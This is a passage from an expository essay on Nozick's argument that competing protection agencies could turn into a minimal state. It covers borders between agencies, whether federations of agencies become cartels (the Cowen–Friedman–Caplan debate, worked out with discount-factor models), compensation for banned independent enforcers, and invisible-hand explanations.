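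The border is sharp only if fighting is decisive. At a point 10 km on A's side of the border, A has a strength of 40 and B has 20. If *m* is 1, B still wins a third of the fights there, and residents can't be sure whom to pay. If *m* is 5, B wins about 3% of them. Nozick's claim that clients of the two agencies would hardly mix therefore holds only if fighting is fairly decisive and strength falls with distance.

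Territory can also add to an agency's strength, because the people who live there pay fees. Suppose A has a strength of 100 and B has 60 when they divide the land equally, and each kilometre that A holds beyond the halfway point adds 0.5 to A's strength and takes 0.5 from B's. If strength falls by 1 for each kilometre from an agency's base, the border settles 90 km from A's base, instead of 70 km without the effect of fees. If each kilometre gained shifts 0.6 instead of 0.5, the border reaches B's base.

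### Politics, technology and alliances

Skaperdas thinks a main weakness of these models is that they treat each state as a single actor interested only in material gain, which leaves out ideas such as legitimacy. Nozick thought legitimacy mattered because people who accept a state's claim to authority pay its taxes and fight its battles partly out of duty, while an openly aggressive agency would have to force its victims to do everything. Agencies also have to control their own guards. Konrad and Skaperdas stress that police and soldiers can rob people more effectively than bandits can, but the men a lord hires in their model never turn on him.

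Most of the models also hold military technology fixed. Better transport could reduce the loss of strength with distance, and new weapons could raise *m* above one, so a rivalry that had been stable for decades might end with one winner. If B expected to lose this way, it might attack while it still had a chance of winning, even though it would lose less at present by settling.

Alliances against the strongest agency could have the opposite effect. In the standard contest success function, the odds between two sides depend only on their own forces. With forces of 50, 30 and 20 and *m* at 2, the strongest agency has a 74% chance against the next strongest and an 86% chance against the weakest. If the two weaker agencies combine their forces, they match the strongest. Skaperdas reports that models of alliances reach no general prediction. Some predict one grand alliance and others several possible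 groupings, and he suspects that history plays a large part in which one forms. Nozick thought other agencies might unite against an outlaw agency, but they would have less reason to unite against one that became dominant while treating their clients fairly.

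## Agreements between agencies: open federation or cartel

In Nozick's third outcome, the clients of two agencies live side by side, and each agency wins about half the fights. The agencies eventually tire of fighting, or they realize after a few skirmishes that it will never end. They agree to take the cases they judge differently to a third judge or court and accept its decision, or they settle in advance which agency handles which cases. Nozick concluded that the agencies, though still separate, had become parts of "one unified federal judicial system".

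In a federation, separate agencies share courts and rules for disputes between their clients. Nozick counted this as a form of dominance. If it is only a market in which competing agencies cooperate, one of his three routes to the state fails.

### One agency or many?

Roy Childs in 1977 and Eric Mack in 1978 objected that separate firms under shared rules are still competitors, so no monopoly has emerged. Rothbard similarly argued in his chapter on Nozick that agencies could use hundreds or thousands of different arbitrators, with no supreme court above them, and that nothing would make these arbitrators a single judicial system.

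Rothbard's version works best if agencies make their agreements in pairs, as Friedman expected. Ten agencies would need 45 agreements to cover every pair, and the 10,000 agencies in Friedman's guess would need almost 50 million. Most pairs would rarely have a dispute and could do without an agreement. But agencies that deal with each other often would have less to negotiate if they joined a common scheme, which looks more like what Nozick described.

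The critics are right that a federation leaves clients free to compare prices and change firms. But Nozick's next step requires only a body that can decide which procedures anyone may use against its clients, and a federation could do that while its members compete for customers. The economist Warren Samuels suspected something similar in 1974. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) summarises his view that agencies enforcing a libertarian legal code would be private in name but equivalent to a government.

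The federation stays open if its members will arbitrate with any outside agency that offers fair terms, because a dissatisfied member can then leave and a newcomer can enter. If they refuse, the federation has become a cartel, a group of suppliers that agree to limit competition and to punish or exclude rivals.

### Cowen's dilemma

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that protection agencies would be unusually good at forming a cartel. Bryan Caplan's *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) explains the reasoning with credit cards. A supermarket can ignore other supermarkets, but a bank that issues Visa cards depends on the Visa network and its other members. Cowen called industries whose firms depend on each other in this way network industries, and thought protection was one because agencies have to arbitrate with their rivals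 to keep the peace.

Ordinary cartels tend to fail because a member cheats by cutting its price or a newcomer undercuts every member. A network of agencies can stop either from doing business by expelling the cheat or refusing to admit the newcomer. Anarcho-capitalists rely on the same power when they say that agencies would shun an outlaw. Caplan quotes Cowen's statement of the dilemma: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

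Friedman (1994), in *Law as a Private Good*, replied that agencies would not have to organise a punishment, because an agency that settles its disputes by violence would go out of business anyway. A simple example supports his argument. Suppose ten agencies have equally many disputes with one another, and one of them refuses all arbitration. It has to fight nine opponents while each of the others fights only one, so its fighting costs are nine times as high as theirs and it must charge its clients more.

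An honest newcomer faces as many fights as an outlaw if the other nine agencies refuse to arbitrate with it, which is a problem for Friedman's argument. But the outlaw gives the others no alternative to fighting, whereas the newcomer has offered to settle, so each of the nine is paying for a fight it could have avoided.

In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen doubted that market forces alone would ruin an outlaw agency, since some customers might like a firm that promised never to hand over a guilty client. If such firms failed, he thought, it would be because the network of agencies threatened them or cut them off, and the network could do the same to a firm that broke a price agreement. Shoppers will use a supermarket that is in a price war, but an agency's customers would stay with a dominant cartel even if an upstart was cheaper, because they don't want an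 agency whose decisions other agencies ignore. The cartel could then divide the territory among its members and start to tax.

Friedman also expected that there would be too many agencies to conspire. Cowen answered that today's many police forces and local governments still collude, and that what matters is how many independent bodies can make a final decision. He added that agencies too numerous to collude would also be too numerous to punish renegades. He thought that many small agencies would, at best, produce many small governments, which would gradually consolidate.

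Cowen later extended the argument with the economist Daniel Sutter in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999). They argued that the conditions that help people produce public goods, which benefit even those who do not contribute, also help them maintain business cartels and racial discrimination.

### Keeping the peace and fixing prices

Agencies that expect to meet again can punish one that cheats by refusing to cooperate with it in future. Powell and Stringham report that the political theorist Michael Taylor applied this idea to anarchy in 1976 and found that cooperation can be stable when its long-run benefits outweigh the short-run gain from cheating.

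Suppose an agency earns *c* a year by cooperating, *t* in the year it cheats, and *p* in every year after that. With *d* again standing for what a dollar in the next period is worth today, permanent cooperation is worth *c*/(1 − *d*), and cheating is worth *t* + *dp*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation pays at least as well if

*d* ≥ (*t* − *c*) / (*t* − *p*)

In the arbitration case, two agencies that obey the arbitrator each earn 100 a year. An agency that ignores a ruling against its client keeps the client happy and earns 120 that year. After that, its rival fights it over every dispute, and the agency earns only 20 a year. Obeying pays if *d* is at least 20/100, or 0.2, and almost any firm that plans to be in business next year values the future more than that.

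Price-fixing is harder to sustain. Suppose peaceful agencies earn 100 a year when they compete on price and 150 when they agree to charge more. An agency that secretly charges slightly less doubles its clients and earns about 300 a year until the others notice. If they respond only by cutting their own prices, its earnings return to 100 a year. Sticking to the agreement then pays only if *d* is at least 150/200, or 0.75. If the others also expel the cheat from arbitration, it earns 20 a year, and the required *d* falls to 0.54.

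An agency is more tempted to cut its price secretly when it has more rivals to take clients from, or when the cut stays hidden for longer. For example, one of ten equal agencies could grow to five times its size and still have only half the market.

| What the price-cutter can do | *d* needed if rivals only cut prices | *d* needed if they also expel it |
|---|---|---|
| Double its clients for one year | 0.75 | 0.54 |
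| Double its clients for two years | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Grow fivefold for one year | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Grow fivefold for two years | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In the bottom row, an agency that values next year's dollar at 95 cents would cheat if it feared only a price war but would keep to the agreement if it expected expulsion, as Cowen's mechanism implies. But every figure in the table is well above 0.2, so agencies can also keep the peace without being able to fix prices across a wide range of discount factors.

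When the condition holds, cooperation can last, but the same agencies could also end up fighting each other indefinitely. The last column also assumes that the other members will carry out the expulsion, though they would lose something by it too.

### Does arbitration enforce itself?

Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, answered that Cowen had missed the difference between self-enforcing arrangements and other arrangements. People follow a convention such as driving on the right because breaking it endangers them. Caplan and Stringham thought membership in an arbitration network was similar, whereas each member of a price cartel gains by breaking the agreement.

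Caplan had made the same distinction ten years earlier. Nobody has to be pressed to join a boycott of a violent firm, since dealing with it may get one's employees killed, so Caplan called this boycott self-interested. He called a boycott of an honest firm that charges less "altruistic", because each participant gives up a profitable deal for the good of the industry. The philosopher Michael Huemer, who defends anarcho-capitalism in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), also thinks each firm's temptation to cheat would undermine a cartel of agencies.

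Jacob Levy (1993), writing to Caplan about his draft, noticed that this distinction requires several networks. He argued that with only one, what benefits the industry is the same as what benefits the boycotter. This is correct if the network can act as a single firm, but it goes too far if the members keep their own profits, since each would still prefer the others to bear the cost of the boycott.

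Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, accepted that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, but denied that arbitration is as simple as agreeing to drive on the right. In their example, a client of the agency Able accuses a client of the agency Baker of violating her rights. Each agency can press its case or back down. Each would most like to press while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight.

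Without an arbitrator, the game has two stable outcomes, one in which Baker backs down and one in which Able does. Both are peaceful, but if the accusation is true, only the first respects the victim's rights. If the agencies expect many more disputes, each has a reason to fight early to establish that the other will back down. Over time, the agency that always backs down loses its customers, as in Nozick's declining spiral.

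An arbitrator can solve this problem by deciding, case by case, who should back down. If Able loses a ruling and expects Baker to press its claim, Able's best response is to give way, so no police are needed to enforce the ruling. To this extent Caplan and Stringham are right. If the arbitrator also ignores the agencies' strength, the agencies in a federation of equals could remain equal.

However, an arrangement in which both agencies ignore the arbitrator and the weaker one always backs down would be just as stable. Nozick avoided this difficulty by assuming the agencies were evenly matched. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), in *Arbitration in Anarchy*, point out that newer models of arbitration without a state typically start with strong and weak parties and do not explain how they became so. A federation's members might start out equal and become unequal for reasons unrelated to its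 courts, such as better weapons, and the strongest would then have less reason to obey those courts.

### Keeping newcomers out

The agencies in a working network also have to decide who its members are, which arbitrators they will use, what rules apply, and what happens to a member that disobeys. Cowen and Sutter argued that agencies organised well enough to do this could also agree to keep competitors out.

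They imagined a new agency called Young Guns. The network's members vote not to admit it and forbid one another to arbitrate with it, so it must either fight in every dispute or keep backing down. Able, a member, would rather settle quietly than fight Young Guns, but the network can threaten to expel Able for settling. A settlement is easier to detect than a secret price cut because it needs an arbitrator, and the network can stop hiring any arbitrator who works for outsiders. The network can also help Able pay for a fight.

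A milder policy would be to offer Young Guns biased arbitration that gives it just enough to prevent a war. Members could also use the threat of expulsion to change the law inside the network. If two-thirds of them can expel an agency, they can order it to ban drugs that it had let its clients use.

Caplan and Stringham's distinction is weaker for disputes with newcomers than for price-fixing. Every member gains by cheating on a fixed price, but a member may not gain by settling with a newcomer. As long as Young Guns is small and likely to back down, Able wins more by standing firm than by accepting a neutral judge, and its clients might leave for a tougher member if it gave way.

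The barrier is less secure once the newcomer can fight back. Suppose clashes with Young Guns cost Able 10 a year, and expulsion would cut its profits from 100 to 20. Able will obey if it expects to be the only member expelled. But if five of the ten members can organise to settle with Young Guns at once, the six agencies form a larger network than the five that remain. The threat of expulsion then fails, because leaving costs the defectors much less and the five loyal members have to fight more than half the market.

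So a network can be closed to newcomers while its members still compete on price. Cowen and Sutter conceded that it might not be able to fix prices, at least at first, because expelling members is costly and several might leave together. They suggested that price competition would end later, if a core of agencies managed to impose taxes and customers could no longer refuse to pay. They called this part of their account more speculative. It requires an extra step, since a club that refuses to arbitrate with outsiders does not yet have the power to tax its own clients.

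Agencies that fail to collude may also be unable to keep the peace. *Violence, access, and competition in the market for protection*, by Rogers, Smith and Wilson, reports a laboratory experiment in which there was much more violence among armed players when they had to compete for the unarmed ones.

### What other networks have done

Both sides turned to other industries for evidence. Caplan and Stringham pointed out that Visa and MasterCard each had thousands of member firms that competed vigorously with one another, and that the two networks also competed. But Caplan had admitted in 1993 that antitrust law might explain the competition inside each network. Card networks also have less need to deal with each other than agencies do, because a shopper can carry two cards, while a robber's agency and his victim's agency must settle with each other or fight.

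American banks before antitrust law are a better test. They formed clearinghouses, associations that settled payments between banks. A clearinghouse examined applicants, audited its members, fined those that broke its rules and could expel them, and an expulsion warned the public that a bank might be unsound. This is close to the organisation that worried Cowen and Sutter, but members could leave it. In New England, banks that resented the rules of the Suffolk Bank's clearing system founded the Bank of Mutual Redemption, and when it opened in 1858, many of the Suffolk's clients moved to it. The Suffolk Bank had no army, whereas a protection network that lost half its members in this way might try to stop them by force.

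Cowen and Sutter's main historical case is the medieval merchant guild, which organised boycotts of cities whose princes seized merchants' property. As trade fell, each remaining merchant became more valuable to the prince. This made the prince's promise to treat those few well believable, which tempted merchants to break the boycott. Guilds stopped them by threatening to expel them. Once organised for protection, guilds often restricted entry to benefit their existing members.

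Their modern case is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which American colleges formed in the early 1900s to make football less violent. In 1952 the association approved penalties for colleges that paid their players. A rival association existed but did not break the limit on pay. Only antitrust lawsuits loosened the limit, and that remedy would not exist under anarchy.

These examples show that some networks formed for a useful purpose become cartels and others don't, but they don't show how often either happens. Caplan and Stringham acknowledged that they had not fully compared network industries with others, though they argued that if Cowen were right, the difference should be too large to miss. Cowen and Sutter replied that governments exist everywhere. That is weak evidence that federations of equals turn into governments, because conquest could have produced the same governments.

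Some of the disagreement is about what people would tolerate. Friedman thought the beliefs of the people with guns are the main restraint on a coup, under a government or under anarchy. Cowen answered that business people are no less power-hungry than officials, and that the owners of a private network could keep the profits of a takeover. A later article in Mises Daily criticized Cowen and Sutter for considering only incentives and overlooking changes in what people want. Such changes could lead a cartel's clients either to rebel or to accept it, so an appeal to ideology helps the anarchists only if they can explain why people would keep believing that a cartel should be resisted.

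### Numbers, entry and interconnection

Having many agencies makes price-fixing harder, because a price-cutter has more clients to win and its rivals have more firms to watch. It does less to stop agencies from jointly excluding others. Even if agencies stop growing at some most efficient size, as Reason's *The Anarchist Reply* argued, agencies of that size can still form one cartel. *Not from Concentrate* (Barry, Hatfield and colleagues) shows that even a large number of firms can collude if they also have to work together, for instance as each other's subcontractors, because they can then reward and punish one another. Friedman's 10,000 agencies would therefore be a safeguard only if they did not all depend on the same few courts.

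The most important condition is probably how much an agency depends on the others. Caplan expected agencies to depend little on each other. Most crime is local, so 20 agencies in Los Angeles would often deal with each other but seldom with agencies in Boston. Agencies would also patrol streets, guard buildings and check alarms, none of which requires a rival's consent. Custom and common law already supply many of the rules, so a network would have few services to withhold.

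In the earlier example, expulsion cut an agency's profits from 100 to 20. If guarding and patrols brought in most of its income, expulsion might leave it with 90. In the table's bottom row, the *d* needed to stop it from cheating would then rise from 0.91 to about 0.953, so an agency that valued next year's dollar at 95 cents would cut its price. But clients who buy protection mainly to recover losses from other agencies' clients would have little use for an expelled agency, even if it guarded them well. Local crime also makes a national cartel less likely, but not a local one. The 20 agencies in Los Angeles would need 190 separate agreements to cover every pair, and they could still form a local network that kept others out.

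A new agency can enter easily if it can survive long enough for established agencies to find it worth settling with. It might start among people who mostly quarrel with one another, have the backing of a distant network, or take several dissatisfied members with it. Without one of these advantages, a small newcomer would lose most of its disputes.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, thought Caplan had reason to be optimistic that ordinary legal business would need little collusion. But he thought severe collusion could do so much harm that even a small chance of it would put most people off. He proposed letting private firms make, judge and enforce law while a central government handled only national defence and antitrust. This would keep entry open, but only by placing the agencies under a government strong enough to defeat them all, which the anarcho-capitalists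 had hoped to do without.

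## Forbidding independent enforcers and compensating them

Whether one agency wins the market or several form a federation, a few people may refuse to join and go on enforcing their own rights, even against the agency's clients. As long as they can do so freely, the agency has no monopoly on force. Nozick argued that the agency may restrict these independents without violating their rights, provided it compensates those the restriction disadvantages.

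He first considered two milder policies. Clients could bar from their land any independents who wouldn't give up private retaliation, which would leave the agency's territory full of holes. But some independents might have helicopters, or weapons that reach across the boundaries, and could still retaliate. The agency could instead let independents punish its clients and penalise only those who turned out to have made a mistake, but an innocent client might be badly hurt or killed before the mistake was discovered.

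### Outlaws, reliable independents and the people in between

How the agency may treat outsiders depends on how dangerous their methods are. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading of Nozick, it may stop outlaws, who set out to violate people's rights or recklessly endanger them, without compensating them. It may not interfere with independents whose methods it knows to be about as reliable as its own, since its clients cannot object to a risk that they themselves impose on others. Some honest people use methods that are riskier than the agency's but not reckless enough to make them outlaws. The agency may stop them from punishing its clients, but it must compensate them for any disadvantage this causes.

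Nozick's example of a bad method is deciding guilt by consulting tea leaves. Someone who sincerely does this could count as honest or as reckless. Nozick did not say exactly where the line between the two falls, and the agency will draw it.

### Stopping people because of the risk they impose

Nozick had to explain why anyone should forbid a risky act instead of allowing it and making the person who does it pay for any harm. One reason is that people fear some harms even when they know they would be compensated. If a stranger tells you that he may break your arm next month and will give you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month worrying, even if $2,000 would fully make up for the injury. If he never does it, nobody pays you for the worry. Another reason is that nothing can compensate a person for some injuries, such as death.

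Another reason is that compensating people only for their loss divides the gains unfairly. Suppose you would pay up to $500 to use my land for a day and I would accept $100. If you may use it without asking and then make up my loss, I get $100 and you keep the entire $400 gain. If you have to ask first, we can bargain over how to split that gain.

Forbidding every risk would be absurd, because mining, railways and driving all endanger bystanders. But Nozick admitted that the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to say how much risk is too much. A fixed limit on expected harm, the probability of harm multiplied by its size, would be too strict. Under that tradition, stealing a penny violates a right, so the limit could be no higher than a penny. A one-in-a-million chance of doing $20,000 of damage has an expected harm of two cents and would exceed it.

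Fear also cannot justify everything Nozick wanted the agency to do. A man who consults his tea leaves once every ten years frightens hardly anyone, yet Nozick thought others could stop him. The small risks from many such people would add up to a serious danger, but the agency would have no right to choose which of them could continue. It has only the rights its clients have handed over, and no client has that right. The agency therefore needs a ground for objecting to each bad procedure separately.

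### Clients' claims against bad procedures

Nozick found this ground in procedural rights, which concern how others may decide that a person is guilty. No method is free of error, and the safeguards that protect innocent people also let more guilty people escape. People weigh these dangers differently, so Nozick thought they must tolerate methods close to their own. But they may resist a method that is much riskier, or one that nobody has shown them is reliable and fair.

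A client can ask the agency to exercise this right for him. The agency will then publish a list of the methods it accepts and punish anyone who uses an unreliable method on a client. Nozick did not think the agency could require its advance approval of every method simply because it wanted to. No individual has that right, since a criminal could then escape punishment by approving nothing.

The hardest case is a guilty client, such as a real thief whom the tea leaves happen to identify. He deserves his punishment, so it is unclear what right of his the punisher has violated, and his agency cannot have a right that he lacks. Nozick suggested that even a guilty person may have a right to a reliable procedure, but he also offered an argument that does not assume this. If you know that an act would violate someone's rights unless a certain fact is true, he argued, you may not do it until you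 have checked that fact as well as you feasibly can. A man who takes a bicycle from a thief without knowing that it is stolen violates no right of the thief's, but he still acts wrongly. Nozick thought the tea-leaf reader likewise acts wrongly even when he is right about the thief, and that others may punish him for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the last step. If "wrongly" means only that the act is morally defective, it does not follow that anyone may forcibly prevent or punish it, since people do many wrong things that others have no right to stop. If "wrongly" means that the act violates a right, Nozick has assumed the procedural right he was trying to do without.

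This is a serious problem for punishing the tea-leaf reader after he has punished a client, but less of one for stopping him beforehand, when the agency does not know whether the client is guilty. Nozick said the agency could then hold off the punisher, investigate, and hand over the client if he turned out to be guilty. It would compensate the punisher for the disadvantages of the delay, or for his full loss if his unfamiliar method proved reliable, and could recover the money from a client who had falsely claimed to be innocent. This more modest power is easier to defend, and it would be enough to let the agency review almost every punishment of its clients.

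Rothbard rejected procedural rights. In the chapter reprinted by Mises Daily, he argued that a genuine right requires others only to refrain from interfering, whereas a right to a low-risk trial requires skilled people to provide one. This objection is weak, because Nozick's right only obliges people not to punish someone until they have good evidence against him. They can always comply by leaving him alone, so no one has to hold a trial.

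### A monopoly without a special right

Everyone, including independents, has the right to resist unreliable procedures, and the agency claims no more than this for its clients. But the right includes stopping other people from exercising it wrongly. When each side considers the other's procedures unreliable, only the stronger side can act on its judgment, so the dominant agency can forbid whatever procedures it considers unreliable. Nozick called this a de facto monopoly, meaning sole effective control that comes from superior strength rather than any special legal or moral right.

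He expected the agency to be biased and tend to judge other people's procedures unreliable, even when they were the same as its own. Rothbard therefore asked why independents could not forbid the agency's risky procedures. They have the right to do so but lack the strength. According to Mises Daily, Childs added that a monopolist would become careless, because careful prosecutions cost money and nobody else could judge its work. David Gordon, a senior fellow at the Ludwig von Mises Institute, similarly objects that the dominant association has no sufficiently safe way to rule out other associations' methods of deciding cases.

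The claim that the agency has no special right survives these objections, but they limit what it can justify. Nozick gave everyone a right to forbid procedures that really are defective, or that nobody has shown to be sound. If the agency forbids a reliable independent who has shown that his methods are sound, it violates his rights by Nozick's own standard, however strong it is. But if the agency honestly accepts every sound rival procedure, it may not have even a de facto monopoly, as the philosopher Jared Warren (2026) points out in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*.

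Rothbard also accused the agency of shutting down independents who settle disputes only among themselves. But in Nozick's account, the agency leaves such disputes alone unless an unwilling victim needs help. He argued that a state, too, could stay out of a quarrel if everyone involved wanted to settle it another way.

Nozick also raised the harder question of whether the agency could forbid people to join a rival. It could argue that a growing rival might one day overpower it and endanger its clients, but everyone else could make the same argument against the agency. In Nozick's illustrative numbers, a person gets 10 and his neighbour gets nothing if he belongs to the dominant agency and the neighbour has no agency. If both join agencies and each tries to prevent the other from joining, they get 5 each. Suppose they would get 7 each if neither joined. Each still does better by joining and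 trying to keep the other out, so they end up with 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which choices that are sensible for each person leave everyone worse off. The state would be the bad result of such a dilemma here, although people often recommend it as a cure for them.

The best way to keep the right to forbid risky enforcement from also covering people who join a rival agency is to ask whether the danger depends on a later decision to do wrong. Joining a rival agency harms nobody unless its members later choose to attack someone, whereas an enforcer who judges guilt by reading tea leaves can hurt an innocent person while trying his best to be just.

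### What the agency owes

Nozick's principle of compensation requires those who forbid others merely risky acts to compensate them for the disadvantages this causes. He argued that the right to forbid an act may be conditional on compensating the people forbidden from doing it. This was his reply to the objection that people either have a right to forbid an act and owe nothing, or have no such right and should stop.

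Nozick used the example of an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. This person might have driven all his life without hurting anyone, and in a society built around cars the ban seriously disadvantages him. Suppose the taxis he needs cost $7,000 a year, while a car would have cost him $4,000 in payments, fuel, insurance and repairs. The people who forbid him to drive owe him the $3,000 difference, which covers the taxis when added to the $4,000 he no longer spends on a car. If the ban is worth only $2,000 to the people it makes safer, they will not be willing to pay for it, and Nozick thought there should then be no ban.

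Compensation covers only how far the ban leaves someone worse off than the normal situation, which can be less than his whole loss. A manufacturer who may not use a dangerous process gets nothing if he can still make a living in other ways, even if the dangerous process was the most profitable. Someone who wants to play Russian roulette on his neighbours also gets nothing. Nozick first tried to explain such cases by limiting the compensation principle to important activities that nearly everyone engages in, such as driving. He then saw that almost any act could count as normal under some description. Russian roulette, for example, could be described as having fun. Measuring the disadvantage avoids much of this difficulty, but Nozick had not worked out a theory of disadvantage and admitted that he was uncomfortable relying on an unfinished principle.

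The epileptic might demand $8,000 to stay off the road if the others had to bargain with him, but Nozick thought he should get only the $3,000. Someone who pays another person not to endanger him is no better off than if that person did not exist, and the same is true of a protection racket's customers. Nozick called such exchanges unproductive and saw no reason to give the seller a share of the gain.

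Rothbard mocked this as the "drop dead" principle. He argued that when two people bid for a painting, each would be better off if the other dropped dead, so Nozick should forbid them to bid. But this overlooks that Nozick would allow a ban only if an act crosses, or might cross, the boundary of someone's rights, and bidding at an auction does neither.

### Why the payment becomes cheap protection

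A ban on private enforcement leaves independents exposed, because they can no longer credibly threaten to punish a client who wrongs them. Nozick thought it would be cheaper for the agency to protect them against its clients than to leave them unprotected and pay for their losses afterwards. Otherwise, he argued, people in general would insure themselves against losses from crime instead of buying protection.

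Protecting them does not mean doing so for free. The agency has to make up the difference between the price of its simplest policy and what the independent can contribute, which is the cash he used to spend on enforcing his own rights plus anything more he can comfortably spare. If the simplest policy costs $600 a year, the sums might look like this:

| Independent | Cash once spent on self-enforcement | More he can comfortably spare | What the agency owes |
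|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | $200 | $1,000 | Nothing |
| Modest income | $200 | $150 | $250 |
| Poor, relied on his own time and effort | $0 | $50 | $550 |

When the agency compensates an independent, it cannot always subtract the full value of the self-protection it has forbidden. A poor independent spent time and energy guarding himself, but he cannot buy a policy with the hours he has saved. If the agency subtracted the value of those hours, he would have to take paid work to afford protection or go without it.

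Once the agency offers protection on these terms to everyone it restricts, it has become a minimal state in Nozick's sense. He thought it had a duty to pay this compensation, though it might not do so. Its clients bear the cost because they benefit from the ban. A client who wanted protection only from ordinary theft and assault, and not from risky private justice, would owe nothing toward the compensation, but Nozick expected almost everyone to buy both kinds of protection.

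Nozick expected few clients to leave to get the subsidy, because only people who would struggle to pay the full price receive it. The subsidised policy also protects independents only against paying clients, not against one another. If disputes are random, it covers about 95% of an independent's disputes when 95 out of 100 people are clients, but only about 60% when 60 are, which makes full membership more attractive.

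According to Mises Daily, Childs predicted a spiral in which the cost of compensation would drive clients away and the agency would have to compensate them too, which would raise its fees again. Warren likewise thinks the lower rate would reward people for holding out. The size of the effect depends on how many people qualify for compensation. If 5 people out of 100 need an average of $400, each of the 95 clients pays about $21 extra. If 20 need it, each of the 80 clients pays $100 extra. People who comfortably paid $600 last year would have no claim, so the spiral would probably stop early if the agency could find out what people can afford. Some would hide their savings, so the agency would need something like a means test.

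Nozick noticed that the same reasoning could lead the public to pay part of poor people's liability insurance. Suppose people may be forbidden to drive if they cannot pay for the accidents they might cause. If insurance costs $800 and a driver can spare only $300, those who forbid him to drive owe him $500. He can use it to buy the insurance, and the ban then no longer applies to him. Nozick was surprised to reach this result from libertarian principles. It suggests that the principle of compensation may support more than police and courts.

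### Does the argument allow too much?

Rothbard thought Nozick's reasoning would support almost anything. He argued that because people who drink commit more crimes and cause more accidents, a state could ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could also lock up young people from a group with a high crime rate and compensate them with good food and job training. In Rothbard's view, the only way to prevent this is to allow force solely against people engaged in an overt act of aggression.

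Nozick's independents, however, are a much more immediate danger than people who drink, because they are about to use force against a particular person who may be innocent. Even under Rothbard's rule, an innocent client could resist, so the dispute is about what the client's agency may do when it does not know whether he is innocent.

Warren accepts that people may defend themselves against someone who points a gun at them, even though it may not be loaded, because pointing it already begins an aggressive act. In his view, they may not use force against people who only make a crime more likely, such as known robbers who meet for pizza. He objects especially that Nozick lets the agency act only because it lacks information about a procedure. The best reply is that the independent can usually supply this information, and it is reasonable to expect someone who is about to punish another person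 to show how he reached his verdict. This supports stopping the punishment until the independent does so, but it gives less support to punishing him afterwards if his verdict was correct.

A different objection, from Rothbard and the legal theorist Randy Barnett, is that compensation is what a wrongdoer owes his victim and cannot make the wrong permissible. You may not smash a neighbour's furniture just because you are willing to pay for it. Warren defends Nozick against the simplest version of this objection, since Nozick held that payment excuses a violation only in special cases, such as stopping people from doing something that endangers others.

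Rothbard also thought that no outsider could know how much compensation was enough, because people value things differently and can lie about it. He wrote that a fervent anarchist might be so distressed by the new state that no sum could console him. But Nozick's principle covers the practical disadvantages of losing a forbidden activity, not distress at living near a state. Outsiders can also look up the prices of substitutes such as taxi rides and protection policies. Nozick did consider paying in cash, though Rothbard claimed he never did.

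The objection is stronger for an independent who distrusts the agency's courts. Protection by those courts is worth little to him, and he cannot use cash to buy back the right to enforce his own claims. If he refuses the offer, he has no protection and is still bound by the ban. Warren finds it implausible that an offer the independent has clearly refused should count as just compensation.

The most fundamental objection is that Nozick treats rights inconsistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Eric Mack's work, distinguishes a property rule, which forbids others to use what is yours without your consent, from a liability rule, which lets them use it if they compensate you for your loss. The encyclopedia argues that Nozick protects the independents' rights only by a liability rule in his case for the state, but returns to a property rule later in the book, when he argues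 against taxing people's earnings.

If rights are only claims to payment, there is a much shorter argument for the state. The agency could take $500 from each person without asking and give him protection that he values at $600. Nobody would be worse off, and Nozick's argument would not need to involve independents, risky procedures or a principle of compensation. But the tax would then be legitimate, and so might other taxes that pay for benefits of equal value.

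Nozick had a possible reply, because he denied that compensating an independent was the same as paying to cross a boundary that protected his risky act. On this reading, nobody has a full right to impose serious risks on others, so the ban takes nothing that a property rule protects, and people's earnings remain fully protected. But then it is less clear why the agency owes the independent anything. The best answer is that fairness requires compensation, since he might never have harmed anyone and the ban makes other people safer at his expense.

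Warren thinks this still abandons what most libertarians mean by rights. He describes a strict view on which crossing someone's boundaries without consent is wrong unless asking is impossible, catastrophe threatens, or the crossing prevents another one, as when someone fleeing a murderer cuts across a stranger's land. He argues that Nozick needs further exceptions for risk and compensation. But an agency that stops a doubtful punishment is also trying to prevent a crossing, namely the punishment of an innocent client, so the exception for preventing crossings might already cover it. Warren is sceptical of that exception, but without it the person fleeing the murderer may not cross the stranger's land either.

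## Whether the process is an invisible hand, and what that would justify

Nozick wanted to show that a state could arise without anyone planning it or violating rights. Locke had thought that both civil government and money needed an agreement. Nozick thought money didn't need one, and he hoped to show that a state could arise without one in much the same way.

In a barter economy, a cobbler who wants bread may not find a baker who needs shoes. He does better to accept something many people want, such as salt, even if he has no use for it, because he can trade it later. As more people accept salt, it becomes safer for others to accept it too. Traders gradually settle on goods that last and are easy to divide and carry, and these goods become money even though each trader only wanted to make the next trade.

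Nozick called this an invisible-hand explanation, which accounts for a pattern that looks designed as the unintended result of people pursuing other ends. He found such explanations satisfying because they do not assume what they are meant to explain. By contrast, saying that people created money by agreeing to have it assumes that they already had the idea of money. Nozick called the opposite of an invisible-hand explanation a hidden-hand explanation, such as a conspiracy theory, which treats apparently unconnected events as somebody's plan.

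Another of his examples was the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, describes a version in which 35 white and 35 black people live in random order along a row of houses. Each person wants only to avoid being in the minority among nine houses, his own and the four on either side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place where he would be satisfied. After two rounds of moves, everyone is content, and the row has six segregated clusters that nobody wanted.

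### Filters and adjustments

Nozick distinguished two ways such patterns arise. In a filtering process, whatever does not fit the pattern disappears. In an equilibrium process, such as the one that produces Schelling's clusters, people adjust to the conditions around them, and each adjustment changes the conditions for others, until the adjustments together produce the pattern.

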